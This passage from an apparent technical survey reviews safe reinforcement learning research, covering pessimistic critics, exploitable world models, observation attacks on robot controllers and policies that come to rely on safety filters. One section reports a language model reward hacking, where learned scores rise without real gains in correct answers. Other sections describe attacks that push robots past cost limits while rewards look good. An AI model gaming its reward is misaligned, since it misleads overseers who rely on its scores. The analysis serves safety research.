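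The formula resembles a confidence bound, but disagreement among the critics measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose the training data for all five critics contains no examples of anyone stepping out from behind the glass partitions, and they predict costs of 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10 for that corridor. The pessimistic estimate is 11, but the true cost is 30. A larger *k* raises the estimated cost more for routes where the critics disagree more, which can make the glass corridor relatively more attractive.

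Pessimism can also weaken the signal the policy learns from. A policy improves by using the gradient of the predicted cost, which shows how small changes in its actions would raise or lower the prediction. If a critic gives every action near a hazard a similarly high cost, the gradient there is close to zero, and the policy learns little about which way to turn. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of each critic's cost map with the true ones on CarGoal2, a task in which a simulated car must reach goals among many hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for a plain critic and 1.95 for a conservative critic, whose training pushes its predictions upwards. The conservative critic separated safe from unsafe areas more accurately, though, with a contrast error of 0.04 against 0.09.

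Their own critic applies most of its conservatism to actions where its estimates are uncertain, with double weight if the predicted cost is above average. Its gradient error was 0.10. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for policies trained with each critic.

| Task | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60; 1.02 | 6.56; 1.03 | 6.55; 0.96 |
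| CarGoal2 | 7.54; 5.65 | 8.65; 5.28 | 8.84; 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12; 5.96 | 5.48; 5.57 | 6.38; 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 2.48; 4.04 | 6.45; 6.49 | 7.69; 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98; 3.18 | −1.53; 3.91 | 3.92; 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19; 0.32 | 4.13; 2.71 | 3.76; 0.20 |

In Bethell and colleagues' table, the conservative critic led to more reward than the plain one in four of the six tasks and to a higher cost in four, though the cost difference in CarGoal1 was only 0.01. These results don't support their description of conservative critics as lowering cost at the expense of reward. On CarButton2 and HalfCheetah, both reward and cost rose sharply, possibly because the cost signal was too weak and training favored reward. If so, an exaggerated estimate of danger produced a less careful policy. However, many of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results.

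These critics were single networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ensemble flattens the gradient. An ensemble's gradient is the gradient of the average estimate plus *k* times the gradient of the disagreement. With a large *k*, the policy mostly learns to go where the critics' estimates agree.

Offline methods often combine pessimism with a second margin, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the logged data. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train their cost critic pessimistically and penalize the policy for departing from the policy that collected the data. They prove that

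$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\; J_c(\pi_b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_b)\sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here π_b is the data-collecting policy and $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step. *D* limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, and $\epsilon_b$ measures how much more π_b's actions cost than the new policy's in the worst state. The bound doesn't depend on the critic, so the policy can't get around it by exploiting the critic's errors. But it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step, $\epsilon_b$ at zero and *D* at 0.01, the bound allows the new policy's discounted cost to exceed π_b's by 1,414, even though no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

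### World models that put policies in the wrong order

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some systems use one to compare plans before acting, while others train a policy on experience simulated by the model. Such a policy can retain the model's biases even after it stops using the model. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it.

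*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy π if the environment behaves according to the transition model *T*, which gives the probability of each next state. Two transition models *T* and *T′* are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

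Suppose a robot in a crowded lobby would get a true reward of 12 for waiting for a gap and 10 for pushing through, because people block its way. A world model in which people always step aside might predict 12 for waiting and 15 for pushing through. The robot's planner would then choose to push through, which is the worse policy.

The main theorem implies that this is almost unavoidable. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. The models are exploitable if some of these policies differ in value under each model and the two models don't rank all of them identically. The result also holds for nearly deterministic policies and for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best reward, so restricting the choice to good policies doesn't help.

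The proof compares the gradients of a policy's value under the two models. If some small change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If no policy allows such a change, the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero. The paper then uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities to show that the two models must rank all policies the same way, which the conditions rule out.

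Limiting the choice to a short list of policies does not always prevent exploitation either. Earlier work showed that for any finite list of policies, apart from a degenerate case, some reward function genuinely differs from the true one but never reverses the policies' order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

Large reversals are easier to rule out than small ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. No two policies can be in opposite orders by more than ε under both models if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

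$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For ε = 1 and a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.1% extends it to about 33 steps. A discount factor of 0.99, which is common in these experiments, corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps, which requires an error of at most about 0.01%. The formula is exact in the worst case, but a particular model may do much better.

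The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will find the pair or that the difference will be large enough to matter. It concerns reward with no cost constraint, but the same mathematics applies to cost, so an imperfect model will usually rank some policies wrongly by safety. Even a correct ranking wouldn't be enough to enforce a cost limit. A model that halves every cost ranks all policies correctly but still lets through a policy with a predicted cost of 25 and a true cost of 50.

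### Planning inside a learned model

Younger tested whether a stronger optimizer exploits a world model more in practice. He trained models offline on logged data from two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. PointGoal2 has more hazards and also forbids contact with vases. Each episode ended at its first violation.

Two of the planners, MPPI and CEM, sample thousands of action sequences, score them in the model, and draw new ones around the best. Younger's own planner uses successive convex programming (SCP), which follows the model's gradients. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats. The main version starts from a plan found by a little sampling, and another starts from its own previous plan.

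In Younger's tests, the gradient-based planner, SCP, did not consistently exploit the model's errors more than the sampling planners did. Younger measured this exploitation as the return the model predicted for a plan minus the discounted return the robot then received. Each planner's average excess was between 2.05 and 2.19 with 10-step plans, 2.20 and 2.44 with 20 steps, and 2.41 and 2.56 with 30. SCP with a sampled start was within the sampling planners' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. SCP without a sampled start had the smallest excess at 10 steps but the largest at 20 and 30.

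Every planner was too optimistic, and the gradient-based planner was no worse than the others as long as it started from a sampled plan. Much of this shared optimism comes from the model's value estimate, which Younger deliberately trained to reflect better-than-average actions in the data.

The comparison leaves out the steps just before every violation, which matter most for safety. Younger used only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so that most of the later return could be measured, and a violation ended the episode. About two thirds of violations happened within the first 300 steps, so most failed episodes contributed little or nothing.

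Another of his measurements tests more directly whether planners exploit errors about safety. The planners used a learned barrier function, which predicts the distance to the nearest violation. If a planner were exploiting the function's errors, violations would often follow plans that the model had classified as safe. With safety margins of at least 0.1 m, this happened 12 times in 720 episodes for SCP with a sampled start, and 7 and 13 times for the two sampling planners given the same computing time. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after a plan that failed the barrier condition in the model. In most cases, the model had predicted the danger, but the planner had no acceptable plan to use.

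That also helps explain what happened when Younger changed the margin, the extra distance plans had to keep from hazards. On PointGoal1, SCP with a sampled start violated the constraint in 57% of episodes without a margin and 7% with a margin of 0.5 m. Its return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On PointGoal2, the violation rate fell from 37% without a margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, but rose to 43% at 0.5 m.

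With a 0.5 m margin, the forbidden circles have a combined area about 2.2 times that of the arena on PointGoal2 and about 1.4 times on PointGoal1, counting overlaps more than once. In 26% of steps on PointGoal2, the planner's chosen plan still broke the barrier condition, and the planner carried it out because it had no fallback. With no margin, this never happened. These results come from 30 episodes per setting and one trained model for each task, but the sampling planners showed the same pattern.

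### Does cautious training make a language model easier to exploit?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution can also backfire by preparing a policy to exploit its reward model later. They trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, offline on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for β, which controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour.

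They then trained each version further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Here the model earned reward from three smaller language models that had learned to score answers, while the researchers separately checked how many answers were correct. They measured reward hacking, meaning a rise in the learned score without a matching rise in correct answers, as

$$G(t)=\frac{\hat r(t)}{|\hat r(0)|+e}-\frac{r(t)}{|r(0)|+e},\qquad \text{damage}=\int_0^T \max\big(G(t),0\big)\,dt,$$

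where $\hat r$ is the learned score, *r* is the share of correct answers, and *e* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between caution and damage, and call it statistically significant. But three results can be ordered in only six ways, so this order would occur by chance one time in six. They also report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between runs.

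The damage score is also doubtful. *G* was negative for most of training, and at the lowest β it fell to −3 million. The formula would give such a value if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later batch had about 36% correct, because it would then divide 0.36 by roughly 0.00000012. After such a first batch, any later correct answer would push *G* far below zero, where the score counts no damage. The least cautious model's low score may therefore be the result of a bad first batch.

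The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of offline caution, because β sets the strength of a penalty during the later training too. The proposed explanation is that cautious training makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to genuinely improve. But the entropy of the answers, which measures their variety, was almost the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with β. The three reward models' scores did differ more on answers from the more cautious versions, with average spreads of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, which fits the explanation.

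A better test would change β only in the offline stage, repeat each run several times, and compare raw scores with raw accuracy. To also test safety constraints, researchers would need to add a learned cost model with its own limit and measure harm independently of that model.

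## Worst-case assumptions: protection inside the set and none beyond it

Unlike confidence bounds and pessimistic critics, a worst-case assumption doesn't require anyone to judge how likely errors of different sizes are. If the delivery robot's perturbation set contains every sensor error of up to 10 cm, the guarantee holds whether a dusty lens or a deliberate attacker causes the error. But training favours policies that would exceed the cost budget if an error of 12 cm occurred.

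### The worst-case constraint

Let $U_\varepsilon$ be the perturbation set of radius ε, and let $J_c(\pi,u)$ be the expected cost of policy π under the disturbance *u*. A disturbance here is a complete rule, which can react to the situation at every step. The constraint is

$$\max_{u\in U_\varepsilon} J_c(\pi,u)\le d.$$

The set can contain different kinds of disturbance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes sets of transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. These cover uncertainty about how the world responds to an action. Liu and colleagues instead alter only what the policy observes. In traffic, the set may contain everything the other drivers could do.

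In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a small grid world where every move succeeded, then made the floor slippery. An ordinary constrained algorithm had learned the shortest path to the goal, which is risky when the robot can slip, while their robust algorithm had learned a longer path that is safe even then. The robust algorithm's guarantee is approximate, because the proof allows the policy to miss the limit by an amount that grows with the size of the set.

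### How optimization uses up the reserve

The mixing argument behind the boundary theorem carries over to worst-case costs. As before, suppose the best permitted policy π\* has slack, and mix it with a better-paid policy π₁ that breaks the limit, but now judge both by their worst-case costs. Before each episode the robot tosses a weighted coin, which selects π₁ with probability *w* and π\* otherwise. Under any single disturbance, the cost of this mixture, π_w, is the weighted average of the two policies' costs, so

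$$\max_u J_c(\pi_w,u)\;\le\;(1-w)\max_u J_c(\pi^*,u)+w\max_u J_c(\pi_1,u).$$

The two sides can differ because the errors that harm one policy most may not be the ones that harm the other most. If *w* is small enough, the right-hand side stays within *d*, and the constraint permits the mixture.

The mixture also earns more than π\*, even if engineers measure worst-case reward, because its worst-case reward is at least the weighted average of its components' worst-case rewards. The best policy's worst-case cost must therefore be exactly *d*.

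In the table, the robot has a budget of 25 and its engineers assume errors of up to 10 cm. For simplicity, the same errors are worst for both policies.

| Policy | Reward | Cost with accurate readings | Worst cost, errors up to 10 cm | Worst cost, errors up to 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Hurried | 20 | 45 | 65 | 80 |
| Careful 80%, hurried 20% | 12 | 13 | 25 | 30.4 |

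With accurate readings, the mixture uses only about half of its budget, so the worst-case constraint creates a reserve. But errors of up to 10 cm can use up the whole reserve. The set of errors up to 12 cm includes all of those errors, so its worst-case cost is at least 25, and higher if any of the additional errors does more harm. The careful policy would have stayed within the budget at 12 cm, but it earns less reward.

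### Where the argument could fail

The argument applies only to tempting problems, where some policy earns more than the best permitted one. Any such policy is unsafe, because a safe policy would be permitted and so couldn't earn more than the best permitted one. Worst-case constraints make tempting problems more common because they rule out more policies. For example, a policy with a cost of 20 in normal conditions and 30 in the worst case satisfies an ordinary budget of 25 but violates the worst-case version.

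The robot must also be able to toss a coin before each episode and remember the result. Under an ordinary cost budget it doesn't need to, because some memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, has the same average reward and cost as the mixture. But when the transition probabilities are uncertain, a memoryless policy that matches the mixture under one set of probabilities generally won't match it under another.

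Ma, Chen and colleagues prove that strong duality can then fail for memoryless policies, so the best Lagrange multipliers may not give the true value of the best permitted policy. The worst conditions for reward may also differ from the worst conditions for cost, a related difficulty that Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) point to in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*.

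*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) recovers strong duality by drawing a policy at random before each episode and keeping it until the end, as in the earlier coin toss. It averages the worst-case values of the individual policies, as if the disturbance could adapt to the draw. The inequality above then becomes an equality, and the boundary argument still works.

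Without a coin, the best policy may or may not have slack. In the counterexample that Ma, Chen and colleagues use, the action that satisfies the constraint also loses reward, so the best memoryless policy takes it exactly as often as the constraint requires. Liu and colleagues suggest that most environments don't need the coin, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost have no gaps between them. The lack of gaps shows that some policy has a cost exactly at the limit, but it doesn't show that this policy earns the most reward.

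Finally, the argument assumes that training finds the best policy and that engineers can compute the worst case. Experiments with trained networks cast doubt on both.

### Attacks that look like good performance

Liu and colleagues tested how altered sensor readings affect policies in six simulated tasks. In the Run tasks, a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" earns reward for moving fast along a corridor and incurs a cost for leaving it or breaking a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, the same robots earn reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted region. They trained ordinary policies with a Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5 per episode.

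They then attacked the policies in two ways. Let *s* be the true state and *s̃* the altered reading, which may differ from *s* by at most ε in each coordinate. The reward attack chooses

$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{\lVert \tilde s-s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q_r$ is a learned prediction of future reward. The cost attack uses the cost critic $Q_c$ instead. Both follow the gradient of the prediction to find a harmful reading.

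Liu and colleagues proved that an attack that raises an optimal policy's reward must also make the policy break the limit. For example, if an attack lowers a car's speed reading, the car accelerates beyond the speed limit and earns more reward, which hides the attack from anyone who monitors only the reward.

In Car-Run, the ordinary policy had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 before the attacks. With ε at 0.05, both attacks raised the reward to 625 and the cost to 184, in episodes of 200 steps. Random errors of the same size raised the cost to only 16.7, still more than three times the limit.

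The table shows all six tasks, with ε at 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. In each pair of attacked costs, the first is the cost under the cost attack and the second is the cost under the reward attack. Liu and colleagues trained the policies in the last two columns while the cost attack altered the policies' readings.

| Task | Ordinary: reward | Ordinary: cost | Ordinary: attacked costs | Trained under attack: reward | Trained under attack: attacked costs |
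|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 184; 184 | 506 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 79; 79 | 263 | 3.0; 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 66; 121 | 615 | 2.2; 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 39; 89 | 270 | 1.4; 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 24; 20 | 310 | 0.9; 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 67; 81 | 122 | 1.9; 9.0 |

The reward attack wasn't always hidden. It raised the reward in four tasks, but lowered it from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle, a drop any operator would notice. The proof requires an attack that raises the reward, but the practical version relies only on a learned critic.

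The boundary theorem doesn't explain why the policies were so vulnerable either. It predicts a cost of 5 before the attack, but four of the six policies had a cost of 1.3 or less. In Car-Run, the policy had used almost none of its budget before the attack, which raised its cost to many times the budget. The all-or-nothing cost is a more likely explanation. A car travelling just below the speed limit incurs no cost, so it can have plenty of unused budget and still be so close to the limit that a small error in the readings pushes it over at nearly every step.

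Liu and colleagues' results with another algorithm, FOCOPS, fit this explanation. Its Car-Run policy had a lower reward, 509, and the cost attack raised its cost to 27, compared with 184 for the other policy.

### Training under attack

Adversarial training, in which the policy learns from altered readings, worked best in Car-Run. It kept the cost near zero under both attacks and lowered the reward before the attack by 10%. The cost attack raised this policy's reward from 506 to 553, but the cost stayed at zero because the policy had been earning less reward than the constraint allowed. In Drone-Circle, the same training reduced the reward by 56%.

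Engineers also have to choose how strong the attacks should be during training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overly strong attacks can make the task impossible to learn, while overly weak ones don't produce a robust policy. Liu and colleagues deal with this by starting with a small perturbation set and enlarging it during training.

In the table, all six policies trained under the cost attack stayed within the cost limit of 5 when facing it, but five of them exceeded the limit under the reward attack. In theory, no attack within the set can cause a higher cost than the cost attack, so a policy that stays within its limit under the cost attack is safe against every error in the set. The practical cost attack must therefore have missed the worst errors.

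This is another way for a policy to exploit a faulty critic. Training removes the weaknesses that the attack can find but gives the policy no reason to avoid the others. Policies trained under the reward attack did somewhat better, exceeding 5 in three of the twelve combinations of task and attack rather than in five of them. Protection inside the set is therefore limited by how well the attack searches for the worst case.

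### How quickly protection fades

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much altered readings can raise the cost. It depends on how smoothly the policy responds to them. Suppose that changing a reading by some distance changes the probability of any set of actions by at most *L* times that distance. For a policy that stays within *d* when its readings are accurate, the cost under attack is at most

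$$d+2L\varepsilon\,c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step, and *p* is the highest probability, from any state, of entering an unsafe state in one step. The bound equals *d* if the policy ignores its readings or the readings are accurate. It rises steadily with ε, both inside the training set and beyond it, and rises more slowly for a smoother policy.

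The bound's numerical values are much less useful than its form. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200. Yet if the altered readings change action probabilities by at most one percentage point, the bound allows the cost to rise by more than 7,000. For the bound to limit the rise to 5, the probabilities could change by at most about 0.006 percentage points.

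Tests at larger radii are more informative. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked policies that Liu and colleagues released. Their attacker can't inspect the policy or its critics. It learns from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and from practice in a copy of the task. It uses these to build a score for how unsafe a state looks, a model of how the robot moves, and a substitute for the policy. It then chooses the readings that should lead the substitute towards high-scoring states.

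The table shows the average cost per episode with ε at 0.10, twice the radius Liu and colleagues report for training the car and four times the radius for the drone. A smoothness penalty discourages a policy from acting differently when its readings change.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under the cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
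| Under the reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty with the cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training provided little protection at this radius. In Car-Circle, it kept the cost at 1.4 under the cost attack at a radius of 0.05, but here the cost was 65.1. In Drone-Run, both adversarially trained policies had higher costs than the ordinary one. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so the differences between methods may be partly due to chance.

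The success of the smoothness penalty is harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues combined it with the cost attack in Car-Circle, the average cost under attack was 91 at a radius of 0.05. A larger perturbation set can't have a milder worst case, so with a cost of 0.8 at a radius of 0.10, either the released policy is much more robust than the average one, or the newer attack missed errors that the older attack had found. The penalty can also reduce reward. In Drone-Run, the policy with the lowest cost under attack had a reward of 553 without an attack, less than half the ordinary policy's 1,137.

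A speed margin gave protection against larger attacks. Fan, Jiang and colleagues also attacked slower Car-Run policies, which earned rewards of 721 to 794, or 7% to 15% less than the ordinary policy's 853. The slower policies' cost stayed at zero for attack radii up to 0.10. At 0.20 it was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy.

The researchers repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its ordinary policy broke the speed limit in 4.2% of steps, close to its training budget of 5%. The attack altered the compressed camera image and speed measurements the policy received, and the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five with random errors of the same maximum size. An attacker would need access to the robot's software to alter these inputs, and the researchers didn't try to fool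 the camera itself.

### Assumptions about other drivers

For a self-driving car, the largest uncertainty may be what other people do. A worst-case constraint treats every other driver as a possible attacker. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a rule that divides responsibility between drivers.

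They use a barrier function *h*, which predicts how close two cars will come over the next second if both keep their speed and direction, then subtracts a minimum gap. Its rate of change has three parts:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=a+b_1+b_2,$$

where *a* is the change if neither driver acts, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the effects of each driver's steering and acceleration. The cars stay safe if *h* never falls faster than α*h*, for a chosen constant α. Under the worst-case rule, the first car must ensure that

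$$a+b_1+\min b_2\ge-\alpha h.$$

A responsibility-aware barrier function instead requires each car *i* to contribute

$$b_i\ge q_i-\tfrac12(a+\alpha h),\qquad q_1+q_2\ge0.$$

A positive *q_i* gives car *i* more than an equal share of the responsibility, and a negative one gives it less. The two requirements add up to the original safety condition, so the cars are safe if both drivers comply.

Suppose *h* is 4 m and α is 0.5 per second, so *h* may fall at up to 2 m/s. If neither driver acts, it falls at 3 m/s, so together they must contribute 1 m/s. An equal split requires 0.5 m/s from each. If the second driver could accelerate enough to contribute −1.5 m/s, the worst-case rule requires 2.5 m/s from the first. If the second driver did so under the equal split, the first would contribute only 0.5 m/s and *h* would fall at 4 m/s, twice the permitted rate.

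Cosner and colleagues used recorded driving in Boston to train a network to choose the shares. It learned, for example, that a driver is more responsible for a car ahead than for one behind. They then tested the three rules as safety filters in 120 simulated ten-second scenarios. To give the filters something to correct, they made the filtered car's planner accelerate more than a human would.

| Measure | Worst case | Equal split | Learned shares |
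|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving data that breaks the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Time off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance covered | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The worst-case rule is overcautious, since it conflicts with 44% of the human driving data. It also created a different danger, because the car spent nearly three times as long off the road as it did with learned shares. Other drivers may learn to take advantage of a car that always yields.

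The safety results are much weaker evidence. In 120 scenarios, 0.8% is one violation and 2.5% is three, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The recklessness was also added to the filtered car, where the filter could correct it. A test of the shared rule's main weakness would make the other drivers reckless.

Optimization makes that weakness worse. The filter changes the planner's commands as little as the rule allows, so when it has to intervene, the car does exactly its share to avoid a collision and doesn't compensate if the other driver does less than theirs. Cosner and colleagues analysed one collision in which the car in front mostly kept to its part of the rule, but the car behind repeatedly broke its part.

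Engineers could compromise by assuming that other drivers fall short of their share by at most a fixed amount. That assumption would define a new perturbation set, and a car trained to save time would again have no guaranteed margin against a driver who fell short by more.

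## Safety filters: when the policy comes to rely on them

Cosner and colleagues added their filters to a finished planner, but engineers often install the filter before training starts, so that the system stays safe while it learns. The filter then prevents the policy's dangerous proposals from having dangerous consequences during training. If the filter always brakes for people, the delivery robot may never learn to slow down for them on its own.

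### How a filter works

A filter has to act before the system reaches the limit. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s towards someone standing still and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs half a metre to stop. At a distance of 0.8 m it still obeys the half-metre rule, but even with full braking it will end up 0.3 m away. The filter therefore works with a smaller safe set, which contains only states from which the system can stay within the constraint indefinitely. For a robot at distance *D* from a stationary person, with speed *v* and braking rate *k*, these are the states where

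$$D-\frac{v^2}{2k}\ge 0.5.$$

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of defining the safe set. An explicit filter uses a formula worked out in advance, like the one above. An implicit filter simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over after the proposed action, and checks that the system would stay within the constraint. The implicit filter doesn't need a formula, but it requires more computation.

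Filters also differ in what they do with an unsafe proposal. A simplex filter switches to the backup controller:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(x,a)\in S\\ a_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the state, *a* is the policy's proposal, *f*(*x*, *a*) is the predicted next state and *S* is the safe set. A barrier filter instead makes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition. With the discrete-time condition from Bista's textbook, it solves

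$$\Phi(x,a)=\arg\min_{a'}\;\lVert a'-a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i\big(f(x,a')\big)\ge(1-\eta)\,h_i(x)\;\text{ for every } i,$$

with one barrier function $h_i$ for each constraint. In the earlier example, where the condition let the robot close the gap to a person by at most 10 cm in one step, a proposal of 30 cm would become 10 cm. A simplex filter would allow all 30 cm if the robot could still stop in time afterwards, and would otherwise brake hard.

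### Testing policies with the filter switched off

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training setup. The three tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. It must also obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. The researchers tested every trained agent over 100 episodes, with the filter on and with it off.

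The table shows the share of successful dockings for agents trained with the PPO algorithm. Each cell gives the share with the filter on, then with it off. The penalty is for speeding if the agent trained without a filter, and for triggering the filter if it trained with one. The middle column averages four filters (simplex and barrier, each in an explicit and an implicit version).

| Training | 2D, implicit simplex | 2D, average of four filters | 3D, implicit simplex |
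|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.73; 0.27 | 0.61; 0.33 | 0.35; 0.27 |
| Penalty only | 0.91; 0.93 | 0.76; 0.76 | 0.81; 0.79 |
| Filter only | 0.92; 0.34 | 0.92; 0.40 | 0.50; 0.44 |
| Filter and penalty | 0.73; 0.46 | 0.87; 0.73 | 0.89; 0.92 |

With the implicit simplex filter in two dimensions, success fell from 92% to 34% when Hamilton and colleagues switched the filter off. It fell less, from 73% to 46%, for agents trained with a penalty for interventions. With an explicit barrier filter and no penalty, success fell from 96% to 23%. In three dimensions, the penalized agents did as well without the filter as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on a filter, and that which ones do depends partly on the random seed.

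A large drop in success when the filter is removed doesn't prove that training with the filter caused the dependence. Agents that had never trained with a filter fell from 73% success with one to 27% without it, because a filter corrects the unsafe actions of any reckless policy. It is more useful to compare how different agents perform with the filter off. In two dimensions, agents trained with only a filter then succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 33% for those trained with neither filter nor penalty. This difference is small compared with the variation between batches of agents. The researchers trained a new batch of ten agents with neither safeguard for each type of filter, and the four batches' success rates without a filter ranged from 20% to 47%.

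Agents trained with the filter therefore seem to have been about as reckless as those trained without it. They learned caution from the penalty instead. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded about three quarters of the time when run without a filter, whether or not they had also trained with one.

The penalty for interventions didn't always work, perhaps because it was very small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001. With the implicit simplex filter in two dimensions, an average episode had 108 interventions, which reduced the reward by about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In three dimensions, the agents trained with only a filter had an average return of −33 even with the filter on. Only the speeding penalty, which Hamilton and colleagues include in every test score, is large enough to explain this, so the filter must have let the craft speed. If the agents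 penalized for interventions also lost 0.1 or more per step for speeding during training, that could be why they learned to manage without the filter.

Success rates can also hide a policy's dependence on its filter. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with only an explicit simplex filter still docked 83% of the time without it, but they broke the speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode.

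Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the filter's action as if the agent had chosen it, so that the agent would learn from the correction. This made PPO's results worse. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. Almost none learned to dock. Dependence was less common with another algorithm, SAC, but its agents rarely docked even with the filter on, so removing it could not lower their success rates much.

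### Policies that rarely trigger the shield

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, because longer waits reduce communication. Their shield predicts how far a pendulum, cart-pole or drone will have tilted by the next decision. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a backup controller takes over and the wait drops to its minimum.

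When the researchers removed the shield, the policies' average waits fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. On the pendulum, for example, the average fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds. But they appear to have trained these policies separately without a shield, so the result shows how a shield affects training, not what happens when a finished policy loses one. They also removed the penalty for triggering the shield, so the shield's effect can't be separated from the penalty's.

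The rate at which the policies triggered the shield is more direct evidence of reliance. The best policies triggered it in 0.4% of steps on the pendulum, 0.04% on the cart-pole and 2% on the drone. Each intervention carried a penalty of 100 points, five to ten times the most a policy could earn in one step.

Even this penalty didn't always stop policies from relying on the shield. These figures come from the best version of each policy saved during training. By the end of training, the policies triggered the shield in about 12% of steps on both the cart-pole and the drone, though this varied greatly between the three seeds. PPO did worse on the pendulum, where its runs either settled on the shortest possible wait or triggered the shield in 45% to 80% of steps when they tried longer ones.

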